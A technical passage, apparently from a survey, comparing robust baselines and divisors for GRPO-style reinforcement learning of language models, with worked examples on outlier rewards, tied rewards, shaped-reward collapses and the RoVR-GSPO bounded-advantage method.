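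Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage c and divides an equal total penalty among the wrong ones. With a half-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 38.5% under GRPO to 43.1% on four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers. On four open-answer benchmarks it barely changed, from 30.0% to 30.1%, and on MATH-500 it fell by three points. The gain on benchmarks where guessing is easy supports their explanation. But the rule penalizes a lone failure heavily. In a group of eight with seven passes, the one recorded failure gets an advantage of −7c. If the scorer is a strict answer checker, that failure may well be a correct answer in an unusual format.

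The weight to give a lone pass therefore depends on the scorer and the type of question. The rule checker in the MATH-500 comparison passed no wrong answers, so when it scores open-answer problems, a lone pass is usually worth learning from. With the model verifier from the same comparison, if the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 88% of the passes on that prompt would be false, and every baseline in the table above would reinforce them.

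## Choosing the divisor

Most methods that replace GRPO's mean with a robust baseline still normalise the advantage by dividing by some measure of spread. No single divisor for the group can both limit an outlier's advantage and preserve the contrast among the other rollouts. The divisor does, however, control how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others, and a poor choice can make training optimise mainly for trivial reward differences.

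### The shared-divisor dilemma

Li and colleagues prove the first point for a group in which one reward has an error of Δ. Let m be a baseline that stays bounded however large Δ becomes, such as a median, and let d be the divisor. The mis-scored rollout j and a correctly scored rollout i have advantages

A_j = (r_j + Δ − m) / d and A_i = (r_i − m) / d.

The numerator of A_j grows in proportion to Δ, while the numerator of A_i stays bounded for every correctly scored rollout i. If d stays bounded, A_j therefore grows without limit. To keep A_j bounded, d must grow at least as fast as Δ, but then every A_i shrinks to zero. If d grows without limit but more slowly than Δ, for example as the square root of Δ, then A_j still grows without limit and every A_i still shrinks to zero.

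If the best reward in Example A is wrongly recorded as 8.0, the median is still 0.45 and the MAD is still 0.2.

| Recorded reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median and MAD | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 37.75 |
| Median and standard deviation around it | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.82 |

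When the divisor is the MAD, the error doesn't change the other seven advantages, but it raises the mis-scored rollout's advantage from 1.75 to 37.75. That is about 14 times what ordinary GRPO gives this rollout, and 86% of the group's total absolute advantage. When the divisor is a standard deviation, the mis-scored rollout's advantage is moderate and the other seven are close to zero.

Dividing a whole group by one number only makes its update larger or smaller, so both rows have the same proportions. The reward of 8.0 is 7.55 above the baseline and neighbouring correct rewards are 0.1 apart, a ratio of 75.5 for any divisor.

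Dividing by a separate leave-one-out standard deviation for each rollout is worse. The mis-scored rollout's standard deviation then excludes its reward of 8.0, while every other rollout's includes it. With leave-one-out medians as baselines, the outlier's advantage is 38 and the other seven advantages lie between −0.15 and 0.11, so both failures occur in the same group.

The solution is to limit each reward or residual before dividing. Clipping recorded rewards to their proper range does this, as does the bounded residual that Li and colleagues use.

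### Five divisors on the same groups

The next table applies five divisors to three groups of eight, always with the median as the baseline. The batch-wide figures are for a batch of 64 groups, where the other 63 are correct copies of Example A. Implementations add a small constant, ε, to prevent division by zero.

| Divisor | Example A: advantage of the 8.0 | Example A: contrast kept among the other seven | Example B: advantage of the lone pass | Rewards 0.501 to 0.508: advantage of the best |
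|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 3.00 | 9% | 3.02 | 1.53 |
| None | 7.55 | 100% | 1 | 0.0035 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 18.7 | 57% | 4.3 | 0.015 |
| MAD | 37.75 | 100% | 1/ε | 1.75 |
| Interquartile range | 21.6 | 100% | 1/ε | 1.00 |

Dividing by the group standard deviation limits the outlier's effect but reduces the contrast among the other advantages. It works when some rewards are tied, since the standard deviation is zero only when all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn. Its weakness is that it can exaggerate small differences. In the last column, rewards that differ by less than 0.01 produce the same advantages as rewards spread from 0.1 to 0.8.

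Without a divisor, advantages stay in the units of the reward. Tied rewards can't cause division by zero, and small differences stay small. An inflated reward also keeps its full size, so limiting recorded rewards matters more here than when dividing by the standard deviation.

A batch-wide standard deviation measures the spread of the centred rewards of all prompts together. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses one because its groups differ in size. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that a batch-wide divisor rescales every advantage in the batch by the same constant, and so preserves convergence guarantees that a group divisor breaks. Ties within a group don't make the batch-wide divisor zero as long as rewards vary within other groups.

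However, an outlier now affects the whole batch. In the example, the single 8.0 reduces the contrast in all 64 groups to 57% of what it would otherwise be. If the scorer had recorded 80, every group would keep only 6.5% of its contrast. The dilemma also applies across the batch, but the limit on the outlier's advantage is much higher, at √512 ≈ 22.6 for 512 rollouts.

The MAD tolerates up to three wrong rewards in a group of eight distinct values, but ties can make it zero. *LaRA* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated training data, explains the usual correction factor of 1.4826, which makes the MAD match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Multiplying the MAD by this factor lowers the outlier's advantage from 37.75 to 25.5, but a MAD of zero stays zero.

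The interquartile range is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. With the usual interpolation, two very large errors in a group of eight can make it arbitrarily large, whereas the MAD requires four. It handles ties somewhat better, because it is nonzero for pass/fail groups with two to six passes, while the MAD is nonzero only at four. But it falls from 1 with three passes to 0.25 with two, so losing one pass quadruples the advantage of the remaining two. On a prompt with a 10% solve rate, 67% of mixed groups have a single pass and therefore an interquartile range of zero.

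### When the MAD is zero

In Example B, the median and the MAD are both 0, so the only pass gets an advantage of 1/ε, which is 10,000 if ε is 10⁻⁴ and 1,000,000 if ε is 10⁻⁶. The size of the update therefore depends on ε, which is there only to prevent division by zero.

*MC-GRPO* has this problem. Its published algorithm has no separate rule for a MAD of zero and gives no value for ε. Its accuracy rewards take only two values on MATH-500 and three on GSM8K, so ties are common.

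With two reward values and an odd group size, the MAD is zero in every group, so all advantages share the factor 1/ε. The optimiser, AdamW, would largely cancel this factor if it multiplied the whole gradient, but the factor does not multiply the training objective's penalty for moving away from a reference policy. That penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.04, would become negligible relative to the advantage term.

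Three reward values create a worse imbalance, because some groups then have a nonzero MAD. Take two groups of five on GSM8K:

- Rewards of 0, 0, 1.5, 2 and 2 have a median of 1.5 and a MAD of 0.5. The advantages are −3, −3, 0, 1 and 1.
- Rewards of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a median of 2 and a MAD of 0. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the one failure has an advantage of −20,000.

The second group's total absolute advantage would exceed that of 2,500 groups like the first combined. MC-GRPO still trained well on GSM8K, so its implementation may treat tied groups differently from the published formula. Anyone reusing it should check the advantages the code computes for a group like the second one before training.

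The MAD does not seem to have contributed much to the results either. In 11 of 15 comparisons, the median baseline did better in Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor, than in GRPO with the MAD as the divisor. With the mean as the baseline, Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in 9 of the 15. Dr. GRPO also drops the length normalisation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the divisor.

*CARE What Fails* (2025), which presents a method for reasoning about images and text, suggests a robust variant that uses a trimmed mean and a MAD "with the same ε". The method compares one correct answer with several wrong ones. With pass/fail rewards, every such group looks like Example B, and the MAD is zero whenever there are at least two wrong answers.

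### Small differences, full-size advantages

The opposite failure, in which a tiny reward difference produces a large advantage, can occur without an outlier or a wrong reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, considers a group whose rewards are all equal except one, which is higher by a tiny amount δ. The standard deviation is proportional to δ, so δ cancels and the slightly better rollout gets the same advantage as a single pass among failures. If the difference is only estimation noise, its sign is random, but the resulting advantage is just as large.

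*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by 100.

Pass/fail rewards largely avoid the problem, because two different rewards always differ by 1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in groups of up to 16 rollouts with both passes and failures, the standard deviation is at least 0.24, which limits the rescaling. In a small experiment on GSM8K with a billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found 52.6% accuracy for GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that removed both the divisor and the length normalisation. The difference between GRPO and these runs was about as large as the difference between the two runs.

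Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger problem for graded rewards, because it hides how far apart they are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get the same advantages after the division, −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In training, multiplying the centred rewards by a constant 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

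The divisor's effect depends on how much the spread differs between groups. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that the divisor made almost no difference where the 95th percentile of group spreads was at most about three times the 5th. In Pendulum with short episodes, the version with the divisor did worse than the version without it. The paper explains that the divisor gave starting positions with barely varying returns as much weight as those with the most to learn.

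### Two collapses under shaped rewards

A shaped reward adds smaller terms, such as a length penalty, to the task reward to guide learning. When every rollout in a group fails the task, the rewards differ only in these smaller terms, and the divisor enlarges those differences.

Wang (2026) ran 74 preregistered training arms to study one such term in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. In the main environment, ALFWorld, a language-model agent carries out household tasks in a text simulation. It makes four attempts per task and earns a reward of 10 for success. At each step it also predicts features of its next observation, such as its location, and earns λ = 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These extra rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, so the term looks harmless.

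Write s_i for the prediction score that attempt i accumulates. If all attempts fail and nothing else separates them,

A_i = λ(s_i − mean(s)) / (λ std(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s).

The coefficient λ cancels, so making the extra reward smaller does not weaken it. Wang tested values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, advantages in all-fail groups reached between 7 and 9, and success fell to 1% or less. (Such values exceed √(G − 1) because the software normalises all the steps of the four attempts together, up to 200 values.)

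| Training on ALFWorld, 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard deviation, prediction reward | 1.0% |
| No divisor, prediction reward | 51.6% |
| No divisor, no prediction reward | 52.6% |
| Standard deviation, prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Standard deviation, prediction reward phased out early | 40.1% |

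The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly and completed no tasks. Wang explains this as a loop in which the agent drifts towards predictable situations, succeeds less often and so produces more all-fail groups. Removing the divisor after the collapse did not reverse it.

Most of these runs used one random seed, so the small differences in the table mean little. But the prediction reward also caused a collapse in a smaller and a larger model, where success fell to zero, compared with 20.9% and 32.8% without the reward. Another control replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the policy could not influence, and success fell to 23.4%. Amplified noise alone therefore did considerable damage, but total collapse required a signal the policy could exploit.

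*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) reports a similar collapse on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3, so the shortest answer scored best when every answer in a group was wrong. The experiment compared three rules for excluding groups from the update, with five rollouts per prompt and 40 training steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

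| Groups excluded | GSM8K, 1.5B: GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B: no divisor | MATH, 7B: GRPO | MATH, 7B: no divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 71.8 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Those with equal shaped rewards | 4.0 | 74.7 | 0 | 63.9 |
| Those with all answers right or all wrong | 75.4 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 66.5 |

The 1.5B model started at about 71.5%. Its answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens in the two collapsed settings. The GRPO figures for GSM8K are averages of four runs, while the others come from single runs.

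The second rule fails because wrong answers of different lengths receive different shaped rewards. While training was healthy, it dropped only about 2 of 32 groups per batch, whereas the third rule dropped 16 to 24. Removing the divisor also works, because it keeps advantages in all-fail groups small relative to those in mixed groups. Yu calculates that in an all-fail group with rewards from −0.30 to −0.05, advantages reach about ±1.4 with the divisor and ±0.12 without it. In a mixed group without the divisor, they reach about ±0.7.

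Amplification did not always cause a collapse. When Yu rewarded the longest wrong answers or wrong answers in the right format, accuracy without any filter was still about 74% after 40 steps, probably because padding and formatting leave the answer in place, while extreme brevity removes it. These were single short runs, so they do not show that such reward terms are safe over a full training run.

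### Noise on prompts with little reward variance

Wrong rewards can be small too, as when a reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, analyse this case for agents that act over several turns. They split each reward into the expected reward for that rollout and random noise with variance σ². If V is the total variance of rewards on the prompt, they prove that the GRPO gradient estimate from K rollouts has a mean squared error of at least

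(1/K) · (σ²/V) · E‖s‖²,

where s is the score of a rollout. They conclude that the floor grows as 1/V, so prompts with little reward variance get the noisiest updates.

The growth has a limit because V includes the noise, so σ²/V, the share of reward variance that is noise, cannot exceed 1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, the shares are 10% and 99%, and the floor is about ten times higher on the second prompt. Without a divisor, the floor is σ²E‖s‖²/K, which is the same on both prompts if their scores are equally long.

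Wang and colleagues recommend training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, keeping enough to cover, for example, 90% of the batch's total variance. This raised GRPO's peak success rate from 12.1% to 21.1% on the puzzle game Sokoban but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation task. PPO, which does not use a group divisor, gained more on average than GRPO, so the benefit does not come only from undoing the divisor's amplification.

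A variance filter is also a poor defence against outliers. In the batch of 64 groups above, the group with the 8.0 has about 120 times the variance of any other, so the filter ranks it first.

### Setting the scale without a group divisor

For graded or shaped rewards, the safest starting point is to clip recorded rewards and multiply the centred values by a fixed constant. The constant needs tuning because it sets the weight of the reward relative to any penalties in the training objective. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments without the filter, Dr. GRPO scored within a point of GRPO on three tasks but reached only 23.2% on FrozenLake, against GRPO's 70.9%. The reward for success there is only 1, so the task gradient may have been too weak relative to the penalties, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

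Someone who wants to keep the group standard deviation as the divisor can set a minimum for it in reward units. A minimum of 0.3 would leave every mixed pass/fail group of eight unchanged, since its standard deviation is at least 0.33. In Yu's all-fail group, this minimum would reduce the largest advantages from about 1.4 to 0.4. The usual ε of 10⁻⁴ or less is far too small to have this effect.

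## Huber-type baselines with bounded advantages

Clipping rewards to their proper range is the simplest protection against an inflated reward, but some rewards have no proper range. A learned reward model can return almost any number, and a genuine speedup has no fixed maximum. Huber-type methods instead limit a reward's influence according to its distance from the rest of the group. If the limit applies only to the baseline, it protects the signs of the advantages but not their contrast, because of the shared-divisor dilemma. RoVR-GSPO, the dual-channel method that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, also limits each residual before dividing. This second limit accounts for most of the benefit in offline tests, but the evidence that it improves training is much weaker.

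### Huber's loss and the score equation

The mean of a group is the number m that minimises the sum of the squared residuals r_i − m, and the median minimises the sum of their absolute values. Huber's loss is squared for small residuals and absolute for large ones. *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) writes it as

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ c, and c|u| − c²/2 otherwise.

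Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives the earlier equation for Huber's estimate:

Σ ψ(r_i − m) = 0, where ψ caps each residual at ±c.

Statisticians call this the score equation, which is unrelated to the score ∇log π of an answer. Each reward pulls the centre m towards itself with a strength of at most c. If c is larger than every residual, the solution is the mean. As c shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the median, because all that matters is whether each reward is above or below m.

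The pseudo-Huber loss replaces the sharp switch at c with a smooth one:

ρ(u) = c² ( √(1 + (u/c)²) − 1 ), ψ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/c)²).

*A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2017) includes the pseudo-Huber loss in a larger family with a shape parameter α. The loss is squared error at α = 2 and pseudo-Huber at α = 1, and as α decreases further, distant values come to have almost no influence. Pseudo-Huber is strictly convex, so its score equation always has exactly one solution.

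The table shows both centres for Example A with the best reward recorded as 8.0.

| Constant c | Huber centre | Pseudo-Huber centre | Correctly scored rollouts with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Unlimited (the mean) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 3 |

In the Huber column, the centre is 0.4 + c/7 for any c between 0.35 and 6.65, because the seven correct rewards average 0.4 and the outlier adds a pull of c. Even a constant of 1, which is small compared with the outlier's reward of 8.0, is more than four times the spread of the correct rewards and reverses the sign of an advantage.

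Deep reinforcement learning has used Huber losses for years to train value functions. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) explains that common implementations apply the Huber function to the prediction errors of a learned value function, so that a few large errors do not dominate its training. GRPO has no learned value function, and here the Huber loss only determines the centre of a handful of rewards.

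### Setting the constant for 8 or 16 rewards

The constant c controls a trade-off between bias and robustness, as *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) notes. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) uses c = σ√(n/t), where σ is the standard deviation of the correct values, n is their number and t rises with the confidence required. At t = 3, c is 1.6σ for eight rewards and 2.3σ for 16. In Example A, the formula works well with the true σ of 0.229, which gives c = 0.37 and a Huber centre of 0.453. Using the recorded standard deviation of 2.52 instead raises c to 4.1 and the centre to 0.99.

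The group's MAD is a safer measure of spread. Textbooks usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 and set c to 1.345 times the result, which retains about 95% of the mean's efficiency in large Gaussian samples. In Example A this gives c = 0.40 and a centre of 0.457. But the MAD is noisy in small groups. Its typical error is roughly 40% for eight Gaussian rewards and 30% for 16, according to the large-sample formula.

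*Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) finds m and c together by adding a second equation, based on an old proposal of Huber's:

Σ ψ(r_i − m)² / c² = t.

A reward farther than c from the centre adds exactly 1 to the left-hand side, however far away it is. With t = 3, the correct rewards of Example A give c = 0.374, and recording the best one as 8.0 raises c only to 0.388. The method can handle fewer than t outliers, which means two in this example. Three would add 3 to the left-hand side by themselves, so c would have to grow until it reached them.

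Both rules fail when rewards tie. In Example B, the MAD is zero, and the second equation has no solution at t = 3 because its left-hand side never exceeds 1.14.

*Adaptive Huber Regression* also describes Lepski's method, which computes a centre for each of several candidate values of σ and chooses among them. With eight rewards, there is too little information for such a choice to be reliable. It is better to borrow information from other groups, which leads to the following procedure for a Huber baseline:

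1. Compute the standard deviation of every recent group whose rewards are not all equal. Set c to 1.345 times the median of these values, and use the same c for the whole batch.
2. For each group, start with m at the group's median.
3. Give each reward a weight of 1 if it is within c of m, and c/|r_i − m| otherwise. For pseudo-Huber, use 1/√(1 + ((r_i − m)/c)²) instead.
4. Replace m with the weighted average of the rewards, and repeat step 3 until m stops changing.
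5. Subtract m from every reward.

If most recent groups look like a correctly scored Example A, c is 0.31 and the centre of the contaminated group is 0.45. With c = 0.5, the reward of 8.0 starts with a weight of 0.066, and m moves from 0.45 to 0.471 in one step and then barely changes. For a leave-one-out baseline, steps 2 to 4 run once per rollout on the other G − 1 rewards. This takes negligible compute compared with generating the answers.

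*Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002) describes an estimator for laboratory measurements repeated three to eight times, so it suits groups of this size. Adler's R implementation solves the score equation with the smooth function ψ(x) = (e^x − 1)/(e^x + 1), where x is the residual divided by the rescaled MAD. The estimate for the contaminated Example A is 0.495, just low enough to keep every sign correct. According to the R Documentation page for *robLoc*, a known scale can replace the MAD. A running estimate from earlier groups could serve as that scale and would also avoid the problem with ties.

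### The centre in RoVR-GSPO

RoVR-GSPO builds its centre in two stages. It first splits the G rewards into B blocks of nearly equal size and computes the pseudo-Huber centre of each block. The median μ₀ of these block centres is the starting estimate.

The median is robust but imprecise, because it uses only the middle one or two block centres. The second stage, the composite-quantile correction, also uses the positions of the others. Let ν/√n be the estimated standard error of a block centre, where n is the block size. For K evenly spaced levels τ_k = k/(K + 1), let Δ_k be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability τ_k. The method counts the block centres below μ₀ + Δ_k ν/√n and compares the count with the expected number, τ_k B. A block centre exactly on the line counts as half. With D the sum of the normal density at all the Δ_k, the corrected centre is

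θ = μ₀ − (ν / (B √n D)) Σ_k (observed count − τ_k B).

Suppose four blocks of four rewards have centres of 0.38, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.70, with a standard error of 0.1, and K is 3. The median is 0.42, and the three lines lie at 0.353, 0.42 and 0.487. The expected numbers of centres below these lines are 1, 2 and 3, and the observed numbers are 0, 2 and 3. The shortfall at the lowest line suggests that 0.42 is too low, so the correction raises it to 0.444. The centre at 0.70 has no more effect than one at 0.50 would.

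In theory, the median of many block centres has 57% more variance than their mean, and the correction with K = 9 reduces this excess to 7%. Li and colleagues confirmed both figures in a simulation with 101 blocks of 32 values, far more blocks than a group of 16 rewards can provide. They also warn that the estimate of ν is unstable in blocks of two or three rewards, so for blocks that small they require an independent estimate or one from earlier batches. With a single block, the correction is zero and θ is the ordinary pseudo-Huber centre.

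### The bounded map and its divisor

The next step is the one that escapes the shared-divisor dilemma. Each residual u = r_i − θ passes through the map

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which leaves small residuals almost unchanged and never exceeds κ in absolute value. This is the pseudo-Huber ψ again, with its own constant κ. The divisor is the root mean square of the mapped residuals, with a small minimum s_min:

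A_i = χ(r_i − θ) / s, where s² = s_min² + (1/G) Σ χ(r_j − θ)².

An inflated reward can therefore add at most κ²/G to the squared divisor. Here is Example A with the centre held at 0.45, κ = 0.5 and a negligible s_min.

| Recorded reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 7.55 |
| Mapped residual | −0.287 | −0.224 | −0.144 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.499 |
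| Advantage | −1.17 | −0.92 | −0.59 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 2.04 |

The advantages of the seven correctly scored rollouts all have the right sign and keep 81% of the contrast that the same formula gives when the last reward is correct, compared with 9% under GRPO. The mis-scored rollout still has the largest advantage in the group, 2.04, and the worst answer would have received the same advantage if the scorer had given it the 8.0. Bounding limits how much a false reward distorts the other advantages, but the update still reinforces the answer that received the false reward.

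A smaller κ protects the other rollouts better but compresses their own differences more.

| κ | Advantage of the 8.0 | Contrast kept among the other seven | Share of a residual of 0.35 that survives the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 95% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 81% | 82% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 55% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 32% | 99% |
| No bound | 2.82 | 9% | 100% |

A κ of about twice the usual spread within a group seems a reasonable starting value. Like c, κ should come from many groups rather than from the group being corrected.

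For pass/fail rewards, the construction can reduce to GRPO. With one block and κ equal to c, the score equation makes the mapped residuals sum to zero. These residuals take one value for passes and another for failures, and after division their squares average 1 if s_min is negligible. GRPO's advantages are the only pair of values that meets both conditions with the passes positive, so Example B again gets 2.65 and −0.38.

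Like GRPO, the method also tends to enlarge trivial differences in reward. Li and colleagues used an s_min of 0.001 in their offline test. With that value, the best rollout in a group with rewards from 0.501 to 0.508 would get an advantage of 1.40, compared with 1.53 under GRPO. A larger s_min would prevent this, just as a larger minimum on the divisor would in GRPO.

Bounding the advantages also changes what training optimises, which a leave-one-out baseline alone does not. Suppose a policy that writes GPU programs usually takes a careful approach that earns a reward of 0.6. An ambitious approach earns 2.0 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.67 and training should reinforce it. With the centre at 0.6 and κ = 0.5, the bounding map turns the residuals 1.4 and −0.6 into 0.47 and −0.38. Their weighted average is −0.10, so training discourages the better approach. Li and colleagues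 bound the distortion of a single residual u by |u|³/(2κ²), which is small for ordinary rewards and large for rare, genuine successes.

### Why two levels of protection need nine rollouts

The block design protects against two patterns of error, a few wrong rewards inside a block and whole blocks of wrong rewards. For the median of the block centres to survive q ruined blocks, there must be at least 2q + 1 blocks. For a block's own centre to survive s wrong rewards, the block must hold at least 2s + 1 rewards. Both together require

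G ≥ (2q + 1)(2s + 1),

which is nine for q = s = 1. Eight rollouts split into blocks of three, three and two, and a single error in the block of two leaves no correct majority there. A group of 16 can survive two ruined blocks and one error in each of the others if it has four blocks of three and one of four.

Blocks do not increase the number of wrong rewards a group can tolerate in the worst case. In a group of nine with three blocks, four errors placed two to a block corrupt two blocks and therefore the median, whereas a single pseudo-Huber centre tolerates any four errors out of nine. Blocks help only when errors cluster in the same way as the blocks, for example if one faulty worker scored all the rollouts in a block. Random blocks within a group are unrelated to the errors, so the published algorithm uses a single block unless the user specifies in advance how errors cluster and how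 many to expect.

### Offline tests

Li and colleagues also examined the centre and the map separately in their offline test on 5,000 groups scored by the InternLM2 reward model. Both robust versions used the same block-based centre, with c = κ = 1. The table gives median results for a shift of 16σ, where σ is again the spread of all saved rewards.

| Method | Shift of the centre | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept |
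|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.000σ | 27.4 times | 0.036 |
| Robust centre only | 0.060σ | 28.2 times | 0.035 |
| Robust centre and bounded map | 0.060σ | 1.9 times | 0.520 |

The robust centre moves far less than the mean but, as the theory predicts, preserves no more contrast on its own. The additional contrast is preserved by the map that bounds the advantages. With a shift of 4σ, the map keeps 0.529 of the contrast, almost the same as with the other shift, because both shifts are far beyond κ.

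The 0.060σ shift is 0.07 in reward units, or 0.42 times the typical standard deviation within a group, so it is not negligible. If rewards are roughly normal, a shift of this size reverses the sign of the advantage for about one correctly scored rollout in six. The shift is this large because c = 1 is six times the typical spread. Reducing c to 0.22, or 1.345 times that spread, would cut the shift by about two thirds. A smaller κ would also help. A rough calculation for normal rewards gives a retained contrast of 0.54 at κ = 1, close to the measured value, and 0.77 at κ = 0.5.

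A second set of simulations examined only the centre. Each trial drew 128 values from a standard normal distribution, split them into eight blocks of 16, and raised 16 of the values by 8. The raised values were either spread evenly, two to a block, or all placed in one block, filling it. The table gives the root mean square error over 3,000 trials.

| Estimator | Errors scattered | Errors in one block |
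|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median of block means | 1.0 | 0.117 |
| Single pseudo-Huber centre | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Median of pseudo-Huber block centres | 0.275 | 0.121 |
| Full RoVR centre | 0.270 | 0.117 |

The blocks and the quantile correction barely improve on a single pseudo-Huber centre when errors are scattered, but they more than halve its error when the bad values fill exactly one block. Without contamination, the RoVR centre has 14% more variance than the mean, and the single pseudo-Huber centre has 7% more. The single centre was also more precise on heavy-tailed data without added errors. It is the better choice for a group of rollouts whose errors have no known link to blocks.

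### Training results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The reward came from either an answer checker or the InternLM2 reward model. They compared RoVR-GSPO with GSPO, the GRPO variant that clips whole answers, on five benchmarks with three runs per setting. RoVR-GSPO had the higher average in all 20 comparisons. Its mean gain with the 4B model was 2.1 points under the answer checker and 4.0 under the reward model. With the 7B model, the gains were 1.3 and 2.0 points, respectively.

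However, RoVR-GSPO has a second part that does not concern rewards. GSPO weights each answer by how much its probability has changed since sampling, averaged over tokens, and the second part makes that average robust to a few unusual tokens. An ablation on the 4B model with the reward model separates the effects of the two parts.

| Benchmark | GSPO | Reward part only | Ratio part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
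| MATH-500 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 75.8 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Minerva Math | 15.8 | 15.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Average gain over GSPO | – | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.97 |

The reward part alone adds 1.00 point. Two thirds of that comes from AIME 2025, where the number of correct answers rises from 8 to 11 out of 90 (30 problems, three runs each). Adding the reward part to the ratio part brings a larger gain of 1.77 points, with the biggest improvement on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

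With three runs on each side, a difference must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. The reward part alone passes this test on only one of the five benchmarks, Gaokao, where it gains a modest 2.1 points and the standard deviation is 0.4. Its gain on AIME is 3.3 points, below the 4.4 needed. The evidence for the combined method is stronger, but most of its gain does not come from the rewards.

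The other two tasks add little evidence. On GovReport, a set of long government reports to summarise, all three overlap scores rose for both models, by 0.001 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. In tool-call annotation, the best score rose from 1.92 to 2.01 on 80 prompts. Each comparison used one run per method, and neither tested the two parts separately.

Li and colleagues' offline test shows that bounding preserves contrast when a reward is wildly wrong, and their training runs show a small gain with ordinary reward-model scores. They did not train on deliberately contaminated rewards, and nobody has yet injected outliers during training to compare bounded advantages with simpler remedies, such as clipping the rewards or using the median.

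### An adaptive estimator tested on noisy rewards

Most of the same researchers had trained on contaminated rewards six months earlier, with a different estimator. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the median of block means, which fails if half the blocks contain a large outlier. When 10% of rewards are wrong at random, a block of seven or more rewards will probably contain at least one wrong reward. The Adaptive Robust Estimator (ARE) therefore replaces each block mean with a robust centre and takes the median of these.

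The block centre uses the same family of losses as RoVR-GSPO, but ARE fits both the shape α and the scale c to the data. It treats the loss as the negative logarithm of a probability density, up to a normalising constant, and chooses the α and c that make the rewards most probable. Minimising the loss itself over α would always select the lowest value, because the loss for every nonzero residual decreases as α falls. The fitted loss can have several minima, so the algorithm starts with squared error and gradually changes α to its fitted value, reweighting the rewards at each step.

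ARE replaces only the mean and keeps the ordinary standard deviation as the divisor, so it does not protect contrast.

In the mathematics experiments, two models each answer a problem, criticise the other's answer and rewrite their own. A model's reward is the score of its rewritten answer plus a bonus for any improvement in its partner's. During training, the researchers added Cauchy noise to the reward model's scores. This noise has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance. The table gives each model's final accuracy in percent under two training configurations, with the GRPO baseline first and ARE second.

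| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0 → 56.6, 55.0 → 55.6 | 22.5 → 32.5, 22.5 → 27.5 | 45.5 → 46.0, 45.5 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 → 51.0, 49.2 → 50.4 | 20.0 → 22.5, 22.5 → 27.5 | 39.7 → 42.6, 39.2 → 40.3 |
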